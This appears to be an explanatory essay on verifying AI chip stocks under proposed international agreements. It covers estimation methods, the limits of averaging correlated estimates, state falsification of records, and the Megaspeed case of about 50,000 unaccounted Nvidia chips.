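# When a treaty party controls the data used to count its AI chips

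## How AI chips are counted and why the count matters

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. These operations make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. Companies including Nvidia, Google and Huawei design these chips, and data centres link thousands of them together. Because advanced AI depends on this hardware, some proposed international agreements would limit the AI computing power that a state may hold or use. Checking whether a state complies with such a limit requires counting its chips.

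The declaring state is the treaty party that reports its chips, together with any firms it can direct. Its report is the declaration. An inspector, who may work for an international body or another treaty party, has to decide whether to believe the declaration, and much of the evidence for or against it comes from the declaring state.

An AI chip is a package of several parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes two main ones. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the computing, and high-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies that feeds it data. Manufacturers join the two on another slice of silicon full of fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. The parts come from different factories, so an outsider estimating how many finished chips exist has more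 than one place to look.

### Proposals for an agreement

No agreement that counts AI chips is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would enforce these limits by controlling AI chips, which are expensive and specialised, and which frontier developers need in thousands. It would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility.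 Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would need about a year to reach 10^24 operations, so a set of chips that small poses little threat to the ban.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a much looser proposal in November 2026. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, whose subjects include risk disclosure and independent checks.

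A declaration under a chip agreement would have to give the number of chips of each model, the sites that hold them, and the date of the count. Inspectors need a figure for each model because models differ in computing power, and they need the sites so they can visit and check. The date matters because stocks grow quickly, and a count that was right in January can be far too low by December.

To add different chip models together, analysts use the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and one Huawei Ascend 910C equals a little under 0.8.

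These are specifications on paper, and performance in use can differ. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, 600,000 of these chips equal 360,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 460,000 on paper. Two governments could therefore agree on the number of chips and still differ by about 100,000 H100-equivalents, unless the treaty fixed the conversion rates.

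### The stock equation

The chip stock is the number of AI chips that a state holds at a given date. It changes in a way that simple bookkeeping can follow:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

- Opening stock is what the state held at the start of the period.
- Production is the number of finished chips that factories on its territory completed during the period.
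- Imports are the chips that entered from abroad, including any that smugglers brought in.
- Exports are the chips that left.
- Retirements are the chips that broke beyond repair, or that their owners scrapped or destroyed.

Errors in this equation carry forward because each closing stock becomes the next opening stock. If one year's production figure omits 50,000 chips, every later total will omit them too until somebody finds them.

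For now, recent production matters far more than old stock. Epoch AI's Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year accounts for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI does not account for retirements in its totals because few chips are wearing out compared with the number being sold. If an agreement froze production, retirements might become the largest change in the chip count, and the inspector would need evidence that each retired chip was really gone.

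Sales figures, the most common basis for a count, also miss some chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 finished but unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had to add these by hand when it estimated how much manufacturing capacity Nvidia had used. Components are a harder problem. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US export controls cut off the supply. A chip count leaves these stacks out, but they were enough for roughly one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, so an inspector would want to see the component stores as well.

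### Estimating production from outside

Production is hard for an outsider to observe directly. Analysts get at it in three indirect ways.

One way to count AI chips is to divide revenue by price. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each share by an estimated average price. For the period to October 2025, this gave 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, and 2.54 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation.

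Another way to estimate the number of chips is to start from advanced packaging capacity. The estimator takes the number of wafers (the silicon discs on which factories process many units together) that the packaging lines can handle, multiplies it by the number of packages on each wafer, and subtracts the share that fail. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most leading AI chips, does not disclose its capacity, but industry analysts whose figures Epoch AI collected put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

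The remaining method starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Each chip model uses a known amount, so dividing the usable supply by the amount per chip gives the maximum number of chips that can be made. This is the most useful method for Huawei, whose production Epoch AI believes is limited by memory supply.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory are useful indicators of AI chip production because AI chips use nearly all of both. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used about 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. They used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers. Apple alone probably used more of the newest type of wafer than all four combined, so a count of logic wafers is a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

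Nvidia offers the best test of the methods because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Compared with those figures, the revenue method's estimates were about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. That is a respectable result, but it slightly overstates the method's accuracy because Epoch AI had already taken Huang's statement into account when it set some of its price ranges.

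The memory method has had a weaker test. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and *The Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. The two totals may match partly because both rely on information from Huawei. Half of Epoch AI's total is a chip model that uses a cheaper kind of memory, and Epoch AI based its estimate for that half on a press report of Huawei's plans.

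The three methods are also less separate in practice than they sound. Epoch AI starts from its own sales estimates to calculate each designer's use of packaging and memory, and it warns that any error in those estimates carries over into the component figures.

### How far the estimates disagree

Epoch AI publishes many of its numbers with a 90% interval, a range it thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. The top of most of these ranges is about twice the bottom. The worldwide total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents.

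The published interval for Huawei's 2025 output is narrower, at 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of 530,000. The underlying estimates, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department, differ by much more than this interval suggests. They cover two models, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
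|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | none given | about 300,000 | none given |
| US Commerce Department | none given | none given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

Bloomberg's figure for the 910C is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis does more detailed work and knows the industry better. Epoch AI also suggested that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. These reasons are fair, but if Bloomberg was right about the 910C, Huawei's output was only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. That range mostly reflects the uncertainty that remains after choosing SemiAnalysis's figure over Bloomberg's.

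Reports differ even on what SemiAnalysis estimated, so an inspector relying on its figure would first have to determine which one to use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the firm projected 805,000 chips for 2025. McGuire attributes to the same firm an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because of a memory shortage.

### What a small error does to a deal

How much of this matters depends on the agreement. A simpler deal than MIRI's would ignore what the chips compute. Once AI reached an agreed level of capability, each side would destroy an agreed fraction of its chips. An inspector can watch a chip being crushed, but it is far harder to be sure that a working chip is not training a forbidden model. The drawback is that even an old AI chip can do useful civilian work, so destroying it is a waste in a way that destroying a surplus nuclear warhead is not. The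 chip's usefulness also gives its owner a commercial reason to keep it off the list.

Supporters of this idea think intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock of AI chips to within about 5%, which they consider accurate enough for a basic version of the deal. They expect serious concealment to begin only after years of ordinary business records have accumulated. They also note that a government that wanted the deal could help by proving its own chip count.

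Sceptics reply that public estimates of Huawei's output differ by half, and they doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. They also point out that a small miscount matters more when the cut is deeper. If a state must destroy 90% of its chips but 5% of its stock was never counted, it keeps the 10% that the deal allows plus the uncounted 5%, or 50% more than the other side intended.

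The exact figure is slightly lower, because the 90% cut applies only to the chips on the list. Of 100 chips, 95 are on the list and the state destroys 85.5 of them, which leaves 14.5. In general, if a deal lets a state keep a fraction *r* of its chips and a fraction *u* of its true stock is uncounted, it keeps *r*(1 − *u*) + *u* of the true stock. With 5% uncounted, a deal to destroy half leaves 52.5% instead of 50%, which hardly matters. A deal to destroy 99% leaves almost 6% instead of 1%.

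An error of 5% is also optimistic given the uncertainty in the public data. If the true stock were 1.5 times the count, a third of the chips would be uncounted, and a state that cut its counted chips by 90% would still hold 40% of its original stock.

For an agreement like MIRI's, even a 5% margin looks too loose. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, 5% of Huawei's 2025 output is about 26,500 H100-equivalents. If someone gathered them in one place and ran them at half their rated speed, they would pass the 10^24 limit in about eleven hours.

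Sceptics also object that China could rationally refuse to trust documents about US chip production that US manufacturers had written and shared, and that the United States could refuse Chinese documents for the same reason. Both would have more reason to refuse if a crisis left little time for checking. More precise estimates would not answer this objection. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, largely because Nvidia reports its revenue and has disclosed shipments directly, so a Chinese inspector using those figures would have to trust the largest US chip company.

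## Common-mode error and how falsification differs from honest bias

Suppose five analysts estimate how many chips a state made last year, and all five estimates are about 10% too low. The analysts may each have had bad luck, they may all have relied on the same out-of-date price, or the state may have given them a false figure. The average is the same in all three cases, but the inspector should respond differently to each.

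Random errors arise separately in each estimate. One analyst might misjudge how many packages fit on a wafer, and another might misread a customs code. Because these mistakes are unrelated, some raise the count and others lower it, so they tend to cancel in an average.

Honest shared bias is an error that several estimates have in common and that nobody introduced to mislead the inspector. If every analyst assumes that 80% of packages pass their final test when the true share is 70%, every count comes out about 14% too high. The bias still counts as honest if it arises because a firm is deceiving somebody other than the inspector.

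Common-mode error is error from a single cause that moves several estimates in the same direction at once. The cause can be an honest bias that the estimates share, or it can be falsification, which means deliberately changing data to mislead the inspector. Falsification causes common-mode error only when several estimates use the changed data, so a forged invoice used in just one estimate does not cause it.

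Engineers use similar terms, but less consistently. The IEC, a standards body for electrical technology, defines common-cause failures as failures with a single cause in items that would otherwise count as independent, and notes that they make backup components less useful. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) also requires a single cause, but adds that the items must fail in the same manner. *Common Mode Failures*, an entry in the oil-drilling glossary IADC Lexicon, requires the same manner of failure but allows different causes. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note from the nuclear industry, found that no standard definition existed. For counting chips, both the single cause and the shared direction matter, because if one cause pushes two estimates in opposite directions, the errors partly cancel out.

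Nuclear inspectors already treat tampering as a separate problem from measurement error. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has entries for two things that a more precise instrument would not provide: evidence that someone tried to alter equipment or data without authority, and measures that show that data came from a particular instrument.

### What averaging can remove

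Let σ be the standard deviation of each estimate's error, which is roughly its typical size. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, where 0 means that they have nothing in common and 1 means that they always move together. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the mean of *n* such estimates is:

variance of the mean = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The variance of the sum contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the total by *n*² gives the formula. The result is easier to picture if each error is split into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the separate part. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, uses the formula to explain a method that averages many decision trees. Adding trees eventually stops helping, so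 the method makes the trees less alike.

The table gives the standard deviation of the mean when each estimate has an error of 15%.

| Correlation ρ | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | Unlimited estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| 0.8 | 13.7% | 13.5% | 13.4% |

The last column is σ√ρ, and the error never falls below it however many estimates the inspector adds. At a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of estimates does no better than five independent ones. In general, *n* correlated estimates are worth *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper on averaging many trading signals, notes that this equivalent number approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general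 problem and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be remarkably low.

Shared error can be very large even when nobody intends it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small AI models to estimate the answers to 529 questions. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Mixing models helped a little. The correlation between different models was 0.59, and at that level thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

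Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see one another's answers and revise their own. The spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Chip analysts' errors could be much less correlated than those of small language models. But analysts read one another's reports, so their estimates could also converge without becoming more accurate.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

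Software engineers once used a technique called N-version programming, which assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is tiny.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference books but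 were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a "gold" program that had already run several million cases. They counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure.

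Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

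Sharing a university did not explain the result. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, and in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved both universities. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

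Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Chip estimates could share errors for either of the suggested reasons. For example, three firms that never speak to each other might all misjudge how to split Nvidia's revenue among its chip models.

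The experiment tested versions of one fairly small program, written mostly by students with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned against generalising from it. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Recent work has found the same pattern in programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman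 and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs gave a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Extra estimates are therefore worth having, but an inspector should expect them to help much less than they would if their errors were independent.

None of these experiments had an adversary. Knight and Leveson's students gained nothing when their programs failed together, and nobody chose the inputs to make the programs fail. The results show how often people make the same errors by accident, so they can't be used as an upper limit on how often errors would coincide if a state arranged them deliberately.

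### Why a correlation does not describe a falsifier

A ρ measured from past estimates would cover falsification too only if falsification behaved like the errors in the formula.

The formula describes errors that scatter around zero, but a state that hides chips wants a low count and can choose how low. Suppose it shifts all five estimates down by 20 percentage points. Their average also falls by 20 points, and it would fall just as far if there were fifty estimates. A constant shift does not change σ or ρ, which measure scatter around the average error, so the formula still gives 11.6%.

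The formula also assumes that errors do not depend on how the inspector uses the estimates. That is reasonable for a mistake about packaging yields, but a state can study the inspector's method before choosing what to falsify. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defenders have probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably would not work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

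Finally, a correlation from past years is useful only if the coming year resembles them. A state has little reason to falsify its chip data before a treaty limits its chips, and much more once hiding chips would give it an advantage. Even a complete record from years before a treaty would therefore contain mostly honest errors. The actual record is also sparse, because the true count rarely becomes known. Nvidia's disclosure of its shipments in 2025 allowed one of the few checks, when no chip treaty was in force.

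Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software whose failures must be extremely rare. Inspectors have a related difficulty, because they may face only one treaty crisis and cannot repeat it many times.

### Whether a wide prior solves the problem

A statistician could reply that all this is an argument against a badly chosen probability distribution, not against using probability. The inspector could put a wide prior on the shared error, meaning a distribution chosen before seeing the data that allows for large mistakes. This prior could give more weight to undercounts and be wider in treaty years. Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox quote, took a similar view of terrorism. They held that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, in the same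 way for attackers as for natural hazards.

This reply has considerable merit. At σ = 15% and ρ = 0.5, the shared and separate parts of the error each have a standard deviation of 10.6%. If the inspector instead assumes a standard deviation of 30% for the shared part, the error of the mean of five estimates rises from 11.6% to 30.4%, and the inspector will no longer mistake close agreement among the estimates for accuracy.

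Widening the prior to allow for more falsification can make the inspector tolerate more of it. Suppose the inspector challenges a declaration only if it falls more than two standard deviations below the average estimate. The gap must then exceed about 23% with the narrow prior and about 61% with the wide one. A better rule would treat great uncertainty as a reason to ask for more evidence, but then the rule would be accounting for falsification, which the prior was supposed to do.

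Probabilities that are correct given what both sides know at the start can also mislead a defender if the attacker will learn more before acting. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, so a defender expects B and guards only against it. But the attacker can first find out whether B would work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Guarding only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000.

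In a companion piece in the same issue, Brown and Cox (2011) add that a judgement about an adversary can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it. They propose instead considering a set of possible probabilities and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. An inspector using this approach would list the falsifications the state could carry out and find the largest undercount among them. This could lead to excessive caution, since no declaration would pass if the list included every imaginable falsification.

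Brown and Cox do not rule out modelling an opponent's choices with probabilities. A prior could work if it were based on a model of what the state can change, what it wants and what it knows about the inspector's method. The inspector would have to revise the prior whenever the method changed, and past correlations would inform only the part of the prior that covers honest error.

### Five hard cases

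Two tests separate the harder cases: whether a single cause moved several estimates in the same direction, and whether somebody changed data to mislead the inspector.

| Case | Common-mode error? | Falsification? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor rounds a figure | Yes, if several estimates use it | No |
| A vendor shades its guidance for investors | Yes, if several estimates use it | No |
| A state orders a firm to misreport | Yes, if several estimates use the report | Yes |
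| A state stops publishing a data series | Only if analysts fill the gap in the same way | No, but it may be adversarial |
| Several analysts repeat a planted rumour | Yes | Yes, if the aim was to mislead the inspector |

Even innocent rounding can matter. If Nvidia's chief executive rounded to the nearest million when he said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the true number could have been anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 million. Any estimate that an analyst adjusts to fit his statement will include the same error.

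The vendor that shades its guidance may be deceiving investors on purpose, but this still counts as honest shared bias because the inspector was not the target. Unlike a falsifier's motive, the vendor's does not depend on the inspector's method, so the inspector can get some idea of the size of the bias by comparing the vendor's past guidance with its later results. This no longer holds if the state asks the firm to keep shading its guidance because doing so also hides chips.

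A state's order to a firm to misreport is the clearest case of both common-mode error and falsification. If only one estimate relies on the firm's report, the other estimates may contradict it. They offer less protection if they also start from the firm's figures, or if the state changes several records together so that the records still agree.

When a state stops publishing a data series, it does not introduce a false figure. It may want to hide something, or it may be protecting trade secrets or saving money. But if analysts all keep using the last published figure while output grows, they will share a common-mode error. Worldwide sales of AI computing power recently grew 2.5-fold in a year. If output grew that much, the analysts' estimates would all be 60% too low. At least the inspector can see that the series has stopped and ask why.

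Some engineering definitions of common-cause failure don't fit the rumour well. IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure* excludes failures that are consequences of each other, which would rule out an analyst who copied another's mistake. For the inspector, it makes no difference whether five analysts heard the rumour separately or four copied the first, because all five estimates rest on one source. A trader who planted the rumour to move a share price would cause the same common-mode error without falsifying anything in the treaty sense. The inspector can often trace the shared source by asking each analyst where the number came from, even if nobody can prove who planted the rumour or why.

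## Who can shape which record

A state can bias several estimates at once only if it can influence the records behind them. A channel is a source of information for an estimate, such as company revenue, customs records or satellite images. A channel is controlled if the declaring state can change, withhold or plant its content without outside help, and uncontrolled otherwise.

Whether a record is controlled depends on which state is making the declaration. Nvidia's accounts, for example, are a controlled channel when the United States is the declaring state and an uncontrolled one when China is. "Controlled" means only that the state could interfere with the record, not that it has.

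### Who writes each record

Nvidia's staff compile its revenue figures, and outside auditors check the annual ones. The chief executive and the finance chief certify each quarterly and annual report. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. US law is more lenient about guidance, a company's forecast of its sales, because honest forecasts often turn out wrong.

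Auditors check Nvidia's total revenue, but counting chips also requires splitting that revenue among chip models. To do this, Epoch AI uses remarks from earnings calls, which auditors don't check.

Chinese vendors give outsiders less information. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is listed in Shanghai and publishes an annual report, and Chinese securities law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for false disclosures. Huawei has no listed shares, so listing rules don't require it to publish one. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, which would make an order to misreport hard to refuse.

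Executives' statements can be more informative than the accounts but are usually less precise. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the shipment totals that analysts now use, and his figure for Blackwell was 6 million chips. Epoch AI explains that he was counting the two logic dies in each package separately, so the number of chips was 3 million. Securities law punishes knowingly false statements to investors wherever an executive makes them, but it doesn't require executives to define their terms or avoid round numbers.

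The foundry (the factory that makes the logic dies) is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC publishes its quarterly revenue from each generation of its manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divides that by an estimated price per wafer to estimate how many wafers TSMC made. Its wafer counts for TSMC's newest process in 2025 were 4% to 13% above SemiAnalysis's figures. TSMC is subject to Taiwan's regulators and, because its shares trade in New York, to US securities law. The figures for its packaging capacity come from industry analysts, who face no legal penalty for an honest mistake and mainly risk their reputation.

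Memory figures come from the manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI calculates the size of the world market in a given quarter by dividing one company's revenue from high-bandwidth memory by its market share, as estimated by Counterpoint Research. This magnifies errors. If a company with a fifth of the market underreported its revenue by $100 million and the share estimate stayed the same, the world total would be $500 million too low. Epoch AI compares its quarterly figures with annual market totals, but one of the main totals also comes from Micron.

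Importers and exporters fill in customs declarations, and each country's customs service stores and publishes them. A trader who lies risks seizure, fines and prison. In one US case over Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported that four defendants each faced up to 20 years for evading export controls and 10 for smuggling. These penalties deter private smugglers, but not a government that wants its own customs service to record something false.

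Analysts work for themselves or their clients, and a foreign state can rarely give them orders, but it can influence what they hear. An analyst who gets a figure on Huawei from company insiders, suppliers or the local press is using information that the Chinese government may be able to shape.

Finally, a vendor can carry out a site audit by sending staff to a customer's data centre to count the chips. But the customer decides which rooms the staff enter, and the vendor may not want to find that a large buyer has broken the rules. The state where the data centre stands can also refuse entry.

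The table shows where each kind of record originates.

| Record | United States | China | Third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor accounts and executives' statements | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom | Huawei, Cambricon | Server makers such as Taiwan's Gigabyte |
| Foundry and packaging data | TSMC's factories in Arizona | SMIC, which makes Cambricon's chips | TSMC in Taiwan |
| Memory sales | Micron | Chinese memory makers | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea |
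| Customs records | US customs | Chinese customs | Malaysian customs, for example |
| Analyst reports | SemiAnalysis, Bernstein | Business media such as 36Kr | TrendForce in Taiwan |
| Vendor site audits | Nvidia supplies the staff | The state can refuse entry | The host state can refuse entry |
| Main deterrents to lying | Prison, fines, investors' lawsuits | Fines and prosecution, if the state chooses to enforce them | Local law, plus US securities law for TSMC |

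The third column matters most to an inspector, because neither the United States nor China can simply order a Taiwanese foundry or a Malaysian customs officer to change a figure. But third states have their own interests. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so a Chinese inspector may not regard TSMC's figures as neutral.

### How far one disclosure moves an estimate

Epoch AI documents its methods in enough detail for an outsider to see what happens when a company releases a number.

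Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips outside China, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. That would mean about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, which is hard to round down to 4 million, or about 4.2 million at $30,000 each. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's figure and partly because Nvidia's revenue may include other server parts. The 2024 range became $25,000 to $32,000, although press and analyst reports put the H100 at $20,000 to $25,000 by late that year.

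The same figure influenced the estimate again in January 2026. Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended, and so count too few chips. Fixing the bug put the estimate of H100 and H200 shipments above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then revised its price assumptions slightly upwards, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. The revision was reasonable if Huang's figure was right, as it probably was, but it further weakens the Hopper comparison as a test of Epoch AI's method.

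A statement by Amazon led to a larger revision. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips existed. It based this on the size of two large data centres, using satellite data and some statements by Amazon. On 5 February, Amazon said in its earnings release that 1.4 million chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million.

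At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100, the cut removed about 730,000 H100-equivalents from the public count. That is more than Huawei's entire output for 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Amazon's number was plausible on other grounds. Epoch AI later calculated a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million from the data centres, and Morgan Stanley had forecast production of 1.1 million for 2025. Even so, the count gave one sentence from Amazon more weight than most of the outside evidence.

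Private conversations can also change an estimate. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which versions of Google's TPU chip the factories had made and when. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5%, but their estimated total computing power rose by 36%.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates and cites no unit count from the company. For 2024, the business news outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000 chips of the 910B model, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both estimated 450,000. The *Financial Times* reported 200,000. How much weight the three similar figures deserve depends on whether they came from separate sources, which readers can't tell from the published numbers.

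Cambricon's count is much more exact but depends even more on the company's own data. Its 2025 annual report says it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436, and gives the growth in production from the year before. Epoch AI uses that growth rate to calculate that Cambricon produced 25,042 chips in 2024, and treats these as its main AI model. Outside analysts' estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 are close to this figure, but the analysts don't publish their models, so outsiders can't tell how much they relied on what Cambricon told them.

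The estimates from packaging and memory can't settle such doubts by themselves, because they start from the same sales estimates. Epoch AI also adds unsold chips using figures from Nvidia's balance sheet, so a calculation that seems to start at the factory depends partly on Nvidia's accounts. Other supply-side data come from sources such as TSMC and the memory makers, so a large enough error might still show up as an implausible share of capacity.

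All this shows that the estimates depend on company disclosures, but it is not evidence that Nvidia, Amazon, Huawei, Cambricon or any other company discussed here falsified anything. An analyst should normally revise an estimate when a company with good access to the facts publishes a better number. But an inspector who uses the revised estimate to check that company is partly comparing the company's figure with itself.

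### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Its customers include Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. US rules generally allow such rentals but forbid sending restricted chips to China without a licence.

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data put Megaspeed's imports at about 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The chips were worth at least $4.6 billion. At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash.

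Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the audit found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000, or 37% of the total. Even if each missing chip were only as powerful as an H100, together they would amount to more than 3,000 times the limit for unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft treaty.

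In *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the gap differently, reporting that Nvidia told US officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. If Nvidia's staff searched for 136,000 chips and found 86,000, chips were missing. If Nvidia undercounted its partners' sales, the chips may have been in the right place and Nvidia's records were incomplete. An inspector would need to know whether one or both of these happened.

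Some of the gap may have innocent explanations. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, which a count of running servers would miss. Other details are harder to explain. Stanciuc notes that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

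Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes physical evidence in China, a Gigabyte rack of 72 Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports Gigabyte's reply that it had shipped the server to Malaysia. If both accounts are right, Gigabyte's record accurately showed a shipment to Malaysia but not the chips' final location in China. One rack is not enough to establish what happened to 50,000 chips, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling any.

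### What Nvidia said, and when

Nvidia's public position changed considerably over 19 months. Some of the company's early statements appear in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (Warren 2026).

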